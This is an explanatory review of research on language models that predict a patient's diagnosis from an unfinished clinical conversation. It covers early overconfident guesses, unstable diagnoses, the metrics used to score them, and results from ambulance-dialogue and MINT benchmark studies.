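# Early overconfident guesses and unstable diagnoses when language models follow a clinical conversation turn by turn

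## Diagnosing a patient while the conversation is still under way

Conversational diagnosis prediction is naming a patient's likely illness from an unfinished medical conversation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt it without special preparation. Someone gives the model the transcript so far and asks what is wrong with the patient, then asks again as the transcript grows. A correct early suggestion could help a doctor or an ambulance crew choose what to check and treat first. However, general-purpose models often name a diagnosis with high confidence after a few lines of talk, then change it as the conversation continues. Most of the research on these failures dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it uses simulated or reconstructed cases instead of live care.

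### One patient, turn by turn

Suppose an ambulance crew reaches a woman of sixty who is awake but confused. *Altered Mental Status* (Sanello, Gausche-Hill and colleagues, 2018), a review of the evidence for California's ambulance services, lists the most common causes as seizures and strokes, drugs and poisons, low blood sugar, and infection. The treatments have little in common, so somebody has to work out the cause. For low blood sugar, the crew can give dextrose, a sugar, into a vein, and the median time to full orientation is then between one and ten minutes. Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose but does not help a patient who has taken no opioids. Clinicians once treated such patients with a "coma cocktail" of dextrose, naloxone and other drugs, but those drugs carry risks of their own, and Sanello and colleagues advise against giving it when the cause is unknown.

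At first the crew knows only what the dispatcher has told them, that the woman is confused, which could be due to low blood sugar, a stroke, an overdose or a seizure. Then her husband mentions that she has diabetes, which makes low blood sugar more likely, though people with diabetes have strokes too. He adds that she took some of his strong painkillers last night, which makes an opioid overdose more likely. Finally a paramedic measures her blood glucose at 38 milligrams per decilitre, well under the 60 at which the California review recommends treatment. EMSA's *Altered Mental Status* (2026), a draft protocol for ambulance crews in San Francisco, has only one yes-or-no branch, which depends on this reading. If the result had been normal, the crew would have ruled out low blood sugar and kept looking among the other three causes.

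Each of these four steps is a turn, a point at which the model receives new text. A turn can be a single utterance or a whole block of findings. The prefix is everything said up to a given turn. At each turn the model either commits (names a diagnosis) or defers (waits for more evidence before naming one). A change from one named diagnosis to another is a flip.

Three models could reach the right diagnosis for this woman in different ways. One answers stroke, then low blood sugar, then overdose, then low blood sugar again, so it ends on the right diagnosis after three flips. Another defers three times and names low blood sugar when the reading comes. The third names low blood sugar as soon as the husband mentions diabetes and keeps that answer. It settles on the right diagnosis earlier than the others, but it bases that diagnosis on a hint. Scoring only the last answer would rate all three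 the same.

Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) define the task formally in *DoC*. Let Y be the set of possible diagnoses and T the number of prefixes in a conversation. At each prefix t, the model produces one action a(t), which is either a member of Y or the special output DEFER. The time of first commitment is the smallest t for which a(t) is not DEFER, or T + 1 if the model never commits. The model continues to produce an action at every prefix, regardless of its earlier answers.

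Studies identify deferrals in different ways. In *DoC*, the model can output DEFER instead of a diagnosis. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance conversations, uses the probability that the model assigns to each of 43 diagnoses and counts any diagnosis at 0.5 or above as a commitment. If none reaches 0.5, the model has deferred. Under this rule, overconfidence leads directly to early answers, because a model that assigns 0.9 to its first guess has committed whether or not the evidence supports that probability.

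Neither rule determines when committing to a diagnosis would have been justified. The label on a recorded conversation gives the final diagnosis but, as Ge and colleagues point out in *DoC*, not the earliest point at which it could have been reliably inferred. They add that an early correct answer may reflect which illnesses are common, or some surface cue, more than anything the patient has said.

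Most of these failures concern zero-shot use, in which the user gives the model instructions but no worked examples, and the model has not been trained on the task. Most people use chatbots this way, and it leaves the model without examples of when to answer.

### Listening and asking

In the ambulance, the crew asks the questions and the model only receives the transcript. Other systems have the model question the patient and decide when to stop, as a doctor would. In *EMSDialog*, Ge and colleagues describe this as the difference between assisting doctors and replacing them. At an emergency scene, medics, the patient and bystanders all talk, and an assisting model can't control what comes up next.

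The harm a mistake can do depends on the model's role. If a listening model says "stroke" at the first turn, the paramedic can still take the glucose reading, and the model will still receive it. The mistake can do harm only through the crew, who may prepare the wrong treatment or look less hard for another cause. Waiting too long is also a problem, because a suggestion is no help once the crew has worked out the answer. After a wrong suggestion, the model must either correct it and look inconsistent or keep to the wrong diagnosis.

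When a model that is questioning a patient answers early, the interview ends, and it may never learn about, say, the patient's diabetes or a reading that would have corrected the diagnosis. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) simulated consultations in which one language model played the doctor and others played the patient and supplied test results. When the researchers cut the number of exchanges from 20 to 10, the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell from 52% to 25%. Because they imposed that limit, the result doesn't measure how often a model stops too early on its own, but it does show how much accuracy can fall when evidence isn't gathered. Accuracy also fell slightly when they allowed 30 exchanges instead of 20.

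Tests also differ in whether they continue after the model's first answer, and many do not. If the model says "stroke" and the test stops, the examiner learns that the answer was wrong, but not whether the model would have dropped it on seeing the glucose reading. Such a test also can't show whether a model with the right answer would have kept it. Studies that forecast whether a conversation will derail usually have the same limit, because the program answers a yes-or-no question and stops once it has predicted trouble. If a test lets the model continue, the model can correct early errors and the examiner can see when it changes its answer. Such a test is harder to score, because one conversation yields a series of answers.

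### The same mistake in doctors

Doctors work with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they have found so far. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, a study of a memory aid against diagnostic error, describes two steps in making this list. The doctor first generates hypotheses, mostly by fast pattern recognition, and then compares them through slower, more analytical reasoning. The doctor moves back and forth between these steps until one diagnosis is the most probable. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before adequately checking the alternatives.

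*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 cases in which internists got the diagnosis wrong, 33 of which involved a death. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and the most common cause was premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. The cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so the sample covers only errors that hospitals noticed and doesn't measure how often premature closure happens in general.

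An experiment with 58 medical students comes closer to the turn-by-turn setting because it varied when a misleading detail appeared. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave the students 12 written cases. Some included a distracting finding, such as an old prostate cancer in a man who actually had liver cirrhosis. The students scored 0.27 out of 1 without the distraction, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. But only the early distraction made the students read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word instead of 0.49, which would be expected if they had already decided on a diagnosis. The instructions told them to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which probably enlarged the effect.

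Premature closure, which means that a doctor stops looking, is a good term for a language model's early answer but a poor one for its switching between diagnoses. A model following a conversation receives every later turn whatever it has already answered, and if it changes its diagnosis five times, it has not settled on one.

### From exam questions to conversations

The first widely used tests of medical language models were single-turn. They used licensing exam questions, in which a paragraph gives the history, examination and test results, and a multiple-choice question follows. Schmidgall and colleagues report that the best score on the United States licensing exam rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, against a pass mark of 60%. But whoever wrote the paragraph had already done much of the work by finding the relevant facts and putting them in order.

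*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) adapted multiple-choice medical questions by giving the model only the patient's age, sex and main complaint at first. The model could then question a simulated patient before giving an answer, which ended the test. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was right 55.8% of the time with the full case and 45.6% with the opening information alone. It still scored 36.7% with only the question and answer options and no patient information, so an early correct answer should be interpreted with caution.

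Letting GPT-3.5 ask questions lowered its accuracy to 42.2%, below what it achieved with the opening information alone. Across the models and both sets of cases, accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms, though GPT-4 gained a little. In most cases the models asked no questions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had asked many questions that could not be answered from the patient's record, and had repeated many others. When they removed the repeats and rewrote the exchanges as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to above the level without questions. So the questions had brought in useful facts, but the model used them less well when they were in the form of a dialogue.

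CRAFT-MD, a test from researchers at Harvard and Stanford published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, had similar results. It ran four models through 2,000 short cases from 12 medical specialties, with one AI program playing the patient and another grading the diagnosis. Harvard Medical School reported that all four did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation, where they often failed to ask for important parts of the history. They also did worse in a back-and-forth exchange than with a summary of the conversation, which fits the rewriting result from *MediQ*. In a later study of neurosurgery questions, *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, the score of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, fell from 89.0% to 60.9% when a conversation with the patient replaced the written case.

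These results are for older models, and they do not establish that the models did worse than people would have in the same position. Diagnosing a simulated patient by typed conversation is hard for physicians too. Three physicians who took the *AgentClinic* consultations under the same rules as the models averaged 54%, with a very wide margin of error, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4.

The drop in accuracy may also reflect several failures at once. A model may fail to ask for information, handle dialogue badly, or answer too soon. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to ask by splitting complete cases into pieces and supplying them turn by turn, without losing information. Ambulance transcripts largely remove it too, because the crew asks the questions. In both designs, the model eventually receives all the information in the case or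 conversation, so researchers can focus on what it answers along the way.

In April 2026, *EMSDialog* by Ge and colleagues described two failures of zero-shot models that diagnose a patient during a conversation. The models make wrong guesses with high confidence early on, when evidence is sparse. They also change their answer frequently as new information arrives, instead of converging on a single diagnosis. The paper's first example is a single cardiac arrest scenario with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

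Either failure can occur without the other. A model might diagnose a stroke from the dispatcher's first sentence and keep that diagnosis after a glucose reading shows low blood sugar, which makes it stable but wrong from the start. Another might give no diagnosis until the reading, identify low blood sugar, and then switch between that and an overdose for the rest of the journey to hospital.

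## How the two failures are measured, and what emergency dialogues showed

Researchers use several measures to score a model's whole series of answers. Most come from older work on incremental language processing, in which a program interprets a sentence while someone is still speaking or typing it. Ge and colleagues adapted these measures to diagnosis in *EMSDialog*, where they scored three untrained language models on staged ambulance calls. In *DoC*, they added a measure of how often a model is wrong after its first answer.

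### Scoring a single conversation

Take the confused woman with low blood sugar again, and suppose that the conversation has ten turns. A model gives these outputs:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | defer | stroke | stroke | seizure | stroke | low sugar | low sugar | seizure | low sugar | low sugar |

First-commit accuracy is the share of conversations in which the first diagnosis named is correct. Last accuracy is the share in which the diagnosis at the end is correct. Write y for the correct diagnosis, c for the turn of the first commitment, T for the last turn and a(t) for the output at turn t. Over N conversations:

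first-commit accuracy = (number of conversations with a(c) = y) / N

last accuracy = (number of conversations with a(T) = y) / N

In this run c is 2 and a(2) is stroke, so the run lowers first-commit accuracy. It raises last accuracy, because a(10) is low blood sugar. *DoC* counts a conversation as wrong if the model never commits, so a model can't improve its first-commit accuracy by deferring throughout the hard cases.

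Earliness is one minus the fraction of the conversation that has passed when the model commits. It has two versions. With f for the first turn at which the model names the correct diagnosis:

first earliness = 1 − c/T

first-correct earliness = 1 − f/T

The run scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 for first earliness and 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 for first-correct earliness. The difference comes from turns 2 to 5, when the model had named only wrong diagnoses.

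A model can get a high first earliness without being right. One that answers "stroke" at turn 1 of every ten-turn conversation scores 0.9, the highest score possible, whatever the patient's condition. First-correct earliness is harder to inflate, but it ignores everything after turn f. The run would still score 0.4 if the model had gone back to seizure at turn 7 and stayed there. A model that switches quickly between diagnoses also has a good chance of naming the right one early.

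Sometimes an early correct answer comes from a quirk of the test data. Hrycyk, Zarcone and Hahn (2021), in *Not So Fast, Classifier*, studied programs that work out what a user wants from an unfinished request. One program classified "I want to hear" as a request for music before the user had mentioned music. The usual scoring method counts this as a correct early prediction, but the program could get the answer from the phrase alone because the phrase occurred only in music requests in that dataset. Hrycyk and colleagues also had people label the unfinished requests, and for many of them the people could not yet tell what the speaker wanted. They argue that a program that already has the right answer at that point has probably learned an accident of the dataset. Nobody has published the same check for the ambulance dialogues, with a group of clinicians judging them utterance by utterance.

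Edit overhead is the usual measure of instability. Let C be the number of times the output changes after the first commitment. Let R be 1 if the first diagnosis was wrong and the model names the correct one later, and 0 otherwise. Then:

edit overhead = (C − R) / C

The output changes at turns 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so C is 5. The model started with a wrong diagnosis and later reached the right one, which takes one change, so R is 1. Edit overhead is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. If the model had changed its diagnosis only once, from stroke to low blood sugar, its edit overhead would have been 0.

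The formula would divide by zero when C is 0, so in *EMSDialog* Ge and colleagues give a model that never changes its answer a score of 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. A model that wrongly answers "stroke" at every turn therefore gets the worst possible score for instability without ever switching. A model that switches at every turn and never reaches the right diagnosis also scores 1. Because the measure mixes error with instability, a high score alone doesn't show which of them a model has.

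The older definition of edit overhead kept instability separate from accuracy. *Incremental Natural Language Processing* (2018) defines edit overhead as the proportion of edits that were unnecessary. An edit is necessary if it leads to the program's own final output, whether or not that output is right. When Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, applied this to tasks with one label per input, they counted the first label as the one necessary edit and every later change as unnecessary. A model that always answers "stroke" therefore makes only the one necessary edit and scores 0. They used the program's own final answer as the reference to study its step-by-step behaviour separately from its accuracy.

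Post-commit error, the measure added in *DoC*, is the share of decisions from the first commitment onward that fail to give the correct diagnosis:

post-commit error = (number of turns from c to T with a(t) ≠ y) / (T − c + 1)

Deferring again after committing also counts as an error. The run has nine decisions from turn 2 onward, and those at turns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 are wrong, so its post-commit error is 5/9, or about 0.56. Ge and colleagues based the measure on *Efficient Encoders for Streaming Sequence Tagging* (2023), which scored a program's partial outputs against both the truth and the program's final output. The two scores differ even in that paper's small worked example, where three of five partial outputs agree with the final output and only two agree with the truth.

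Some invented runs show how much the measures can differ. In each ten-turn run, the model defers at turn 1 and the correct diagnosis is low blood sugar.

| Outputs from turn 2 | Changes | Edit overhead (*EMSDialog*) | Edit overhead (older definition) | Post-commit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run above | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Stroke at every turn | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Stroke until turn 9, then low blood sugar | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
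| Low blood sugar, except for stroke at turn 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Under the *EMSDialog* definition of edit overhead, a model that is wrong until the last turn gets a perfect score, because its only change was necessary. A model that starts with the correct diagnosis and then changes it gets the worst score, 1, even if it is wrong at only one turn, because it had nothing to correct. Post-commit error ranks these two models more sensibly, but it doesn't distinguish a model that keeps one wrong diagnosis from one that switches among several.

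None of these measures gives the turn at which a model stops changing its diagnosis, which is turn 9 in the run above. Madureira and Schlangen measured this with correction time, the fraction of the input a program has received when it makes its final decision. Ge and colleagues do not report correction time for the ambulance dialogues. Their earliness figures show when the models first answered, which can be long before they stopped switching diagnoses.

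### The staged ambulance calls

Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether synthetic ambulance dialogues make good training material. As a baseline, *EMSDialog* included three Qwen3 models without further training, with 0.6, 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). After every utterance, the models updated their probabilities for the 43 diagnoses, with 0.5 as the threshold for committing to one.

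The test set had 60 dialogues, averaging 117 utterances. Most utterances are only a few words long. The dialogues vary a lot in length, and the examples printed in *DoC* range from 31 to 333 utterances. Each dialogue has one correct label. The models had to choose from 43 diagnoses, although only nine of them occur as correct labels.

Ge and colleagues call these dialogues "real-world" in *EMSDialog* and on the project's web page. But a table in the paper lists both source collections as role-play, and *DoC* describes the 60 dialogues as transcribed simulations. So the speakers were real people acting out emergencies. People playing patients may describe symptoms more clearly, or in a more standard order, than frightened patients would, and the results don't show how much difference that makes.

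Ge and colleagues ran each model three times, with plain instructions and also with a prompt to reason step by step. These are the averages, in percent:

| Model and prompt | First accuracy | Confidence at first diagnosis | Last accuracy | Confidence at last diagnosis | First earliness | First-correct earliness | Edit overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, plain | 0 | 75 | 12 | 76 | 93 | 74 | 96 |
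| 4 billion, plain | 38 | 89 | 60 | 94 | 93 | 80 | 84 |
| 32 billion, plain | 64 | 88 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 85 | 57 |
| 0.6 billion, step by step | 9 | 78 | 19 | 81 | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| 4 billion, step by step | 30 | 88 | 62 | 96 | 95 | 82 | 73 |
| 32 billion, step by step | 51 | 82 | 77 | 93 | 94 | 89 | 60 |

With plain instructions, all three models first committed to a diagnosis when 7% to 8% of the conversation had passed, or after roughly eight utterances in a dialogue of average length. *DoC* includes the transcript of a stroke case with 254 utterances, in which the 7% mark falls at utterance 18, as a crew member is asking, "What's going on?" A bystander mentions slurred speech two utterances later. In a heatstroke case with 31 utterances, the 7% mark falls at utterance 2, when the patient has said only that they are terribly sick and need help. Ge and colleagues don't report when the models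 committed in each dialogue, so these positions only illustrate the average.

The models could have waited much longer and still been useful. According to *DoC*, the crew first said the correct diagnosis aloud 62% of the way through these dialogues on average, or around utterance 72, though they may well have suspected it earlier. A clinician who read the same transcripts a little at a time, with the names of diagnoses hidden, first committed to a diagnosis 19% of the way through.

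### Wrong first answers, given with confidence

With plain instructions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model got no first diagnosis right in three runs, though its average confidence was 75%. The 4-billion model's first diagnosis was right 38% of the time at 89% confidence, and the 32-billion model's was right 64% of the time at 88%. A crew relying on stated confidence would have trusted the two larger models about equally, although the 32-billion model was right far more often.

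The 0.5 threshold partly explains these confidence figures. A model can't commit to a diagnosis with confidence below 0.5, so its average confidence at the first diagnosis has to be at least 50%. But if its confidence matched its accuracy, its first diagnosis would also be right at least half the time. Only the 32-billion-parameter model reached that level, and its accuracy was still 24 points below its confidence.

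Ge and colleagues do not explain how they obtained probabilities from the untrained models. They could have asked each model to state a probability, or calculated one from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. These methods can give different results for the same answer, so the size of the gap may depend partly on which one they used. The smallest model's first diagnoses would still be wrong with either method.

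The larger models were more accurate, but first earliness was almost the same at all three sizes, so the 32-billion model made better guesses from about the same amount of conversation. Sixty dialogues are enough to support that broad pattern, because sampling error on a score of 64% is about 12 points in either direction and the two larger models differ by 26. The small variation that Ge and colleagues report between runs, mostly under three points, shows that a model behaves similarly when given the same 60 dialogues again, but it is little guide to results on another 60. All three models come from one family, so they may share tendencies that models from other developers don't have.

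### What happened after the first answer

Between the first diagnosis and the last, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the 32-billion-parameter model, or about 13 and 10 of the 60 dialogues. Both models therefore corrected more diagnoses than they spoiled. Their confidence rose by only five or six points because it had started so high.

Some of the improvement may have come from models reading the diagnosis in the transcript. In *DoC*, Ge and colleagues masked diagnosis names in the transcripts so that a model couldn't copy them from the crew. They describe no such step in *EMSDialog*. If the names were still there, a model could have switched to the right diagnosis in the second half of many dialogues because a paramedic had just said it. Last accuracy would then overstate how well the models reasoned. First accuracy would be less affected,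 since the models usually committed to a diagnosis long before the crew named it.

Edit overhead was 96%, 84% and 57% from the smallest model to the largest. These percentages don't directly measure switching, because a constant wrong answer also scores 100%. But combined with first accuracy, they give a minimum for how often a model left a correct first diagnosis. The 32-billion-parameter model's first diagnosis was wrong in 36% of dialogues. Even if all of those had the maximum edit overhead, they would add only 36 points to the average of 57. The other 21 points must come from dialogues in which the first diagnosis was right, and these add to the average only if the model later changed that diagnosis. So the model left a correct first diagnosis, at least for a while, in 21% or more of all dialogues, which is about a third of those it had started correctly.

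The same calculation for the 4-billion model also gives at least 21% of all dialogues, more than half of those it had started correctly. The calculation assumes that Ge and colleagues averaged both measures over the same dialogues. The true figures are higher if any dialogue that began with a wrong diagnosis scored less than the maximum. So the two larger models did drop correct diagnoses, and their high edit overhead does not come only from wrong answers that never changed.

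The calculation is uninformative for the smallest model, which had no correct first diagnoses to drop. Its first-correct earliness is also hard to interpret. It was 74%, although the model ended on the right diagnosis in only 12% of dialogues. In *DoC*, a dialogue in which the right diagnosis never appears scores 0 for first-correct earliness. *EMSDialog* doesn't state whether it used the same rule. If it did, the smallest model must have named the right diagnosis in about three quarters of the dialogues, then changed to a wrong one in most of them. If it instead left those dialogues out of the average, the 74% may describe only a handful.

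### Reasoning step by step

In this test, asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made all three commit to a diagnosis even sooner, although this technique often improves results on problems with several steps. The two larger models gave their first diagnosis after about six utterances, two or three fewer than with plain instructions. Their first accuracy fell from 38% to 30% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 64% to 51% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model gave its first diagnosis after about four utterances, but its first accuracy rose from 0% to 9%.

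Ge and colleagues did not test why this happened. The loss of accuracy could come from the timing alone, since an earlier answer rests on less evidence. The answers may come earlier because a written argument usually ends in a conclusion, so writing one may push a single diagnosis past 0.5 when the evidence would support several. This is a guess, and testing it would require holding the timing fixed.

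The step-by-step prompt had some benefits. The 32-billion model first named the correct diagnosis after about 13 utterances instead of 18, even though its first answer was wrong more often. Edit overhead fell from 84% to 73% for the 4-billion model but rose slightly for the other two. Final accuracy in the larger models was similar under the two prompts, 60% against 62% and 81% against 77%, and with 60 dialogues those differences are too small to mean much. The 13-point fall in the 32-billion model's first-answer accuracy is more substantial, but it amounts to only about eight dialogues, a small number on which to base general advice about prompts.

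### How much depends on the threshold

With a fixed threshold, a tiny change in probability can count as a decision to answer. If a model gives stroke a probability of 0.48 at one turn and 0.52 at the next, it has gone from deferring to committing. A higher threshold would have made first answers later and probably more accurate.

A slightly higher threshold might not have changed much, however. The 4-billion and 32-billion models averaged 88% or 89% confidence at the first diagnosis, so at least six in ten of their first diagnoses must have had confidence above 0.7 and would have passed a threshold set there. To stop them, Ge and colleagues would have had to set the threshold close to 1, and even then wrong answers given with near-certainty would have passed.

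A later result for the 4-billion model suggests that how the model is asked matters a great deal. In *DoC*, Ge and colleagues gave the model an explicit option to defer and told it to commit only when the evidence supported a diagnosis with high confidence. On the same 60 dialogues, first-commit accuracy rose from 38% to 73%, and edit overhead fell from 84% to 47%. First-correct earliness also fell, from 80% to 63%, which means the model reached the right diagnosis later.

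The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new instructions, because other parts of the test had changed too. The model gave an output after every second utterance instead of every one, which leaves fewer chances to switch. Ge and colleagues had masked the diagnosis names, which should have made the task harder. They had also merged the adult and child versions of the same protocol, such as those for cardiac arrest and seizure, which cut the list from 43 diagnoses to 35. With the longer list, a model that recognised a seizure but chose the version for the wrong age group could have been marked wrong. No published comparison changes only the threshold or only the instructions.

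The test set has only nine diagnoses, which also limits what the 73% shows. When Ge and colleagues gave each diagnosis equal weight, using a score that also counts false alarms, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43% at its first commitment. The gap suggests that the model did well on common diagnoses and poorly on some of the rarer ones. *EMSDialog* reports no such breakdown for its own zero-shot results, so its averages may hide a similar difference.

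## What makes a model answer before it has heard enough

One of the ambulance models answered later and more accurately when Ge and colleagues gave it an explicit option to defer, so early answers may depend partly on how the model is asked. Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by changing when a model sees the diagnostic question. They also moved laboratory results within a case to see whether a striking finding prompts an answer. Other researchers attribute early answers to training that rewards helpfulness, or to a tendency to build on earlier guesses, but their evidence is weaker.

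### The question first or last

Fang and colleagues' benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 written cases from five collections of medical questions. MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, supplies 600 of them. A language model cut each case into pieces, reworded each piece as a sentence of conversation and gave it one of 13 labels, such as vital signs, medication history or laboratory results. The average case is only about 125 words long and takes about nine turns to present.

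Splitting a case into pieces could lose information. To check, Fang and colleagues joined the pieces back together and gave them to the models in a single message. Accuracy averaged only 0.76 points lower than with the original text.

They then gave the pieces to 11 models one at a time, in two ways. In the question-first version, the model sees the question and answer options before it knows anything about the patient. At every turn it can wait, answer or change its answer, and it is told to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last version, the pieces arrive in the same order, but the model sees the question and options only at the final turn, so it answers once. Fang and colleagues describe this version as an analytic control, not a way to use a model in practice, where an ambulance crew, for example, wants to know the diagnosis from the start.

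When the question came first, models' first answers were on average about 20 points less accurate than their answers when it came last. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 76.5% of its first answers right in the question-first version and 95.0% right in the question-last version. The widest gap was 62.6 points, for the medically trained model Med42-70B on a set of skin cases.

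Fang and colleagues also report that over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. In the abstract they present this as a finding about the models in general, but they discuss it alongside a chart for GPT-5-mini alone, so it may apply only to that model.

### Too little evidence or too little patience

The 20-point gap doesn't prove that the models did anything wrong. A first answer uses only part of the case, while a question-last answer uses all of it, so even an ideal diagnostician would do worse on the first answer. A doctor who always answers on becoming 80% sure, and judges that certainty perfectly, will be right 80% of the time on first answers and more often with the whole case. Whether 80% is too early depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which MINT's instructions don't specify. They let the model decide when it has sufficient information and change its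 answer later.

The fault is answering when the information is plainly insufficient, despite the instruction to wait. The worst form of this failure, and the easiest to establish, occurs at the first turn of the question-first version, when the model has no information about the patient. Fang and colleagues call the share of cases answered at this point the guess rate. Under the same instructions, it was 99.9% for Med42-70B, 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

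Med42-70B still guessed correctly about 41% of the time in the nine-turn cases, much as GPT-3.5 did in *MediQ* when given only the question and options.

After the first turn, hasty answers are harder to tell from reasonable ones. Of the answers given within two turns, 18.5% were wrong. If that figure is for GPT-5-mini, its earliest answers were wrong about as often as its first answers in general, which were wrong about 20% of the time in the nine-turn cases. This could happen if the model answered the easy cases early and waited on the harder ones.

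Fang and colleagues also split the cases into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns, and first-answer accuracy on MedQA stayed between 76% and 81%. A model that always answered at the second or third turn would have seen much less evidence in the 16-turn version, so its accuracy should have dropped further. This suggests that when a model answers depends partly on how much evidence it has seen. A proper test needs to mark the turn at which the evidence becomes sufficient. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) marks that turn and reports that, in 49% to 78% of cases with a wrong premature answer, depending on the model, the model ranked the right diagnosis first once it had seen enough evidence.

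Accuracy at the end of the case is a better measure of lasting harm, because by then the model has received every fact. GPT-5-mini scored 94.8% at the end of the question-first MedQA cases, almost the same as the 95.5% it scored with the full case in one message. It had corrected nearly all its early errors, though someone who acted on its first answer could still have been misled.

Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 53.3% with the full case and 50.2% when it received the case in pieces with the question last. With the question first, it finished at 29.8%, so most of the drop came from putting the question first. Med42-70B also finished lower with the question first (68.3%) than with the question last (79.0%).

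Answering early may have made these two models' final answers less accurate, but the position of the question could also have done so. In the question-first version, the question and options are many turns back by the time the last piece of information arrives. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. Putting the question before the image instead of after it, with identical content, lowered one model's accuracy by 8.1 points on one test and 9.5 on another. MINT doesn't include a version that shows the question first but accepts no answer until the last turn, which would help separate the two causes.

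### Patience and accuracy

Fang and colleagues compared nine of the models on cases with exactly nine turns, where turn 1 is the question. All figures except the turn and the gap are percentages.

| Model | Average turn of first answer | Cases never answered | First-answer accuracy | Full-case accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 46.7 | 77.3 | 86.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 90.1 | 96.5 | 6.4 |
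| Qwen3-4B | 4.9 | 7.1 | 56.8 | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 2.2 | 82.0 | 96.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 1.6 | 80.4 | 96.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 1.1 | 67.8 | 90.0 | 22.2 |
| Med42-8B | 2.4 | 26.4 | 44.8 | 82.8 | 38.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 1.2 | 13.7 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 37.6 |
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 90.7 | 50.0 |

The models that waited longer before answering generally lost less accuracy. Medical training did not guarantee a longer wait, because the model that waited longest and the three that waited least are all medical models.

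However, the table makes models that wait before answering look more accurate than they are. MedGemma-27B answered only 53.3% of the cases, so its first-answer accuracy of 77.3% must exclude the cases it never answered. If those count as wrong, its accuracy falls to about 41%, the same as that of Med42-70B, which guessed before receiving any information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls to about 70%, below GPT-5-mini at about 79%.

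Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had not answered 22% of these cases after receiving the last piece, although it got 96.5% right when given the whole case at once. MINT's instructions don't include the number of pieces, so the model may have been waiting for more.

### Laboratory results

Fang and colleagues tested whether some findings prompt an answer more than others, using the 249 MedQA cases that contain laboratory results. They placed the same result at turn 2, 5 or 10 and left the facts of the case unchanged. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at the turn containing the result in 75.0% of cases when that was turn 2, 13.9% when it was turn 5 and 8.3% when it was turn 10.

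Those percentages probably don't cover all 249 cases. They are exactly 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, and Fang and colleagues label them in their chart as results for ten-turn cases.

The drop from 75.0% to 8.3% also overstates how much the effect depends on timing. GPT-5-mini usually gives its first answer well before turn 10, so few cases were left in which a late result could prompt one. Fang and colleagues also report that first answers overall came earlier when the laboratory result did, which is better evidence that these results prompt models to answer.

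Answering on a laboratory result can be right. A glucose reading of 38, for example, is a good reason to diagnose low blood sugar in the confused woman. Fang and colleagues therefore separated diseases that depend on laboratory tests, such as hormonal, infectious and blood diseases, from those that depend on them less, such as skin and neurological diseases. With the result at turn 2, GPT-5-mini answered at once in 88.0% of the laboratory-dependent cases and 45.5% of the others. Like a sensible doctor, it answered more readily when the result was more informative. The 45.5% is more worrying, but it seems to be only five of 11 cases.

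GPT-5-mini gave its first answer sooner when the result came early, but those answers were about as accurate overall as when the result came later. Across all 249 cases, 76.8% were correct with the result early, 77.6% with it in the middle and 77.1% with it late.

Fang and colleagues argue that the harm falls on diseases that depend less on laboratory tests, and their results by specialty give this some support. In dermatology, neurology and paediatrics combined, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in 20 of 31 cases when the result came early and 26 of 31 when it came late. In endocrinology, infectious disease, and blood and cancer medicine, it was right in 71 of 88 cases either way. But a difference of six cases could easily be due to chance. The three other models in this comparison gained at most three cases in the first group when the result came late.

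According to the abstract, holding back such evidence also prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number matches the accuracy gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers and its question-last answers when the laboratory result came at turn 10 in both versions. It therefore seems to measure the effect of moving the question rather than the laboratory result.

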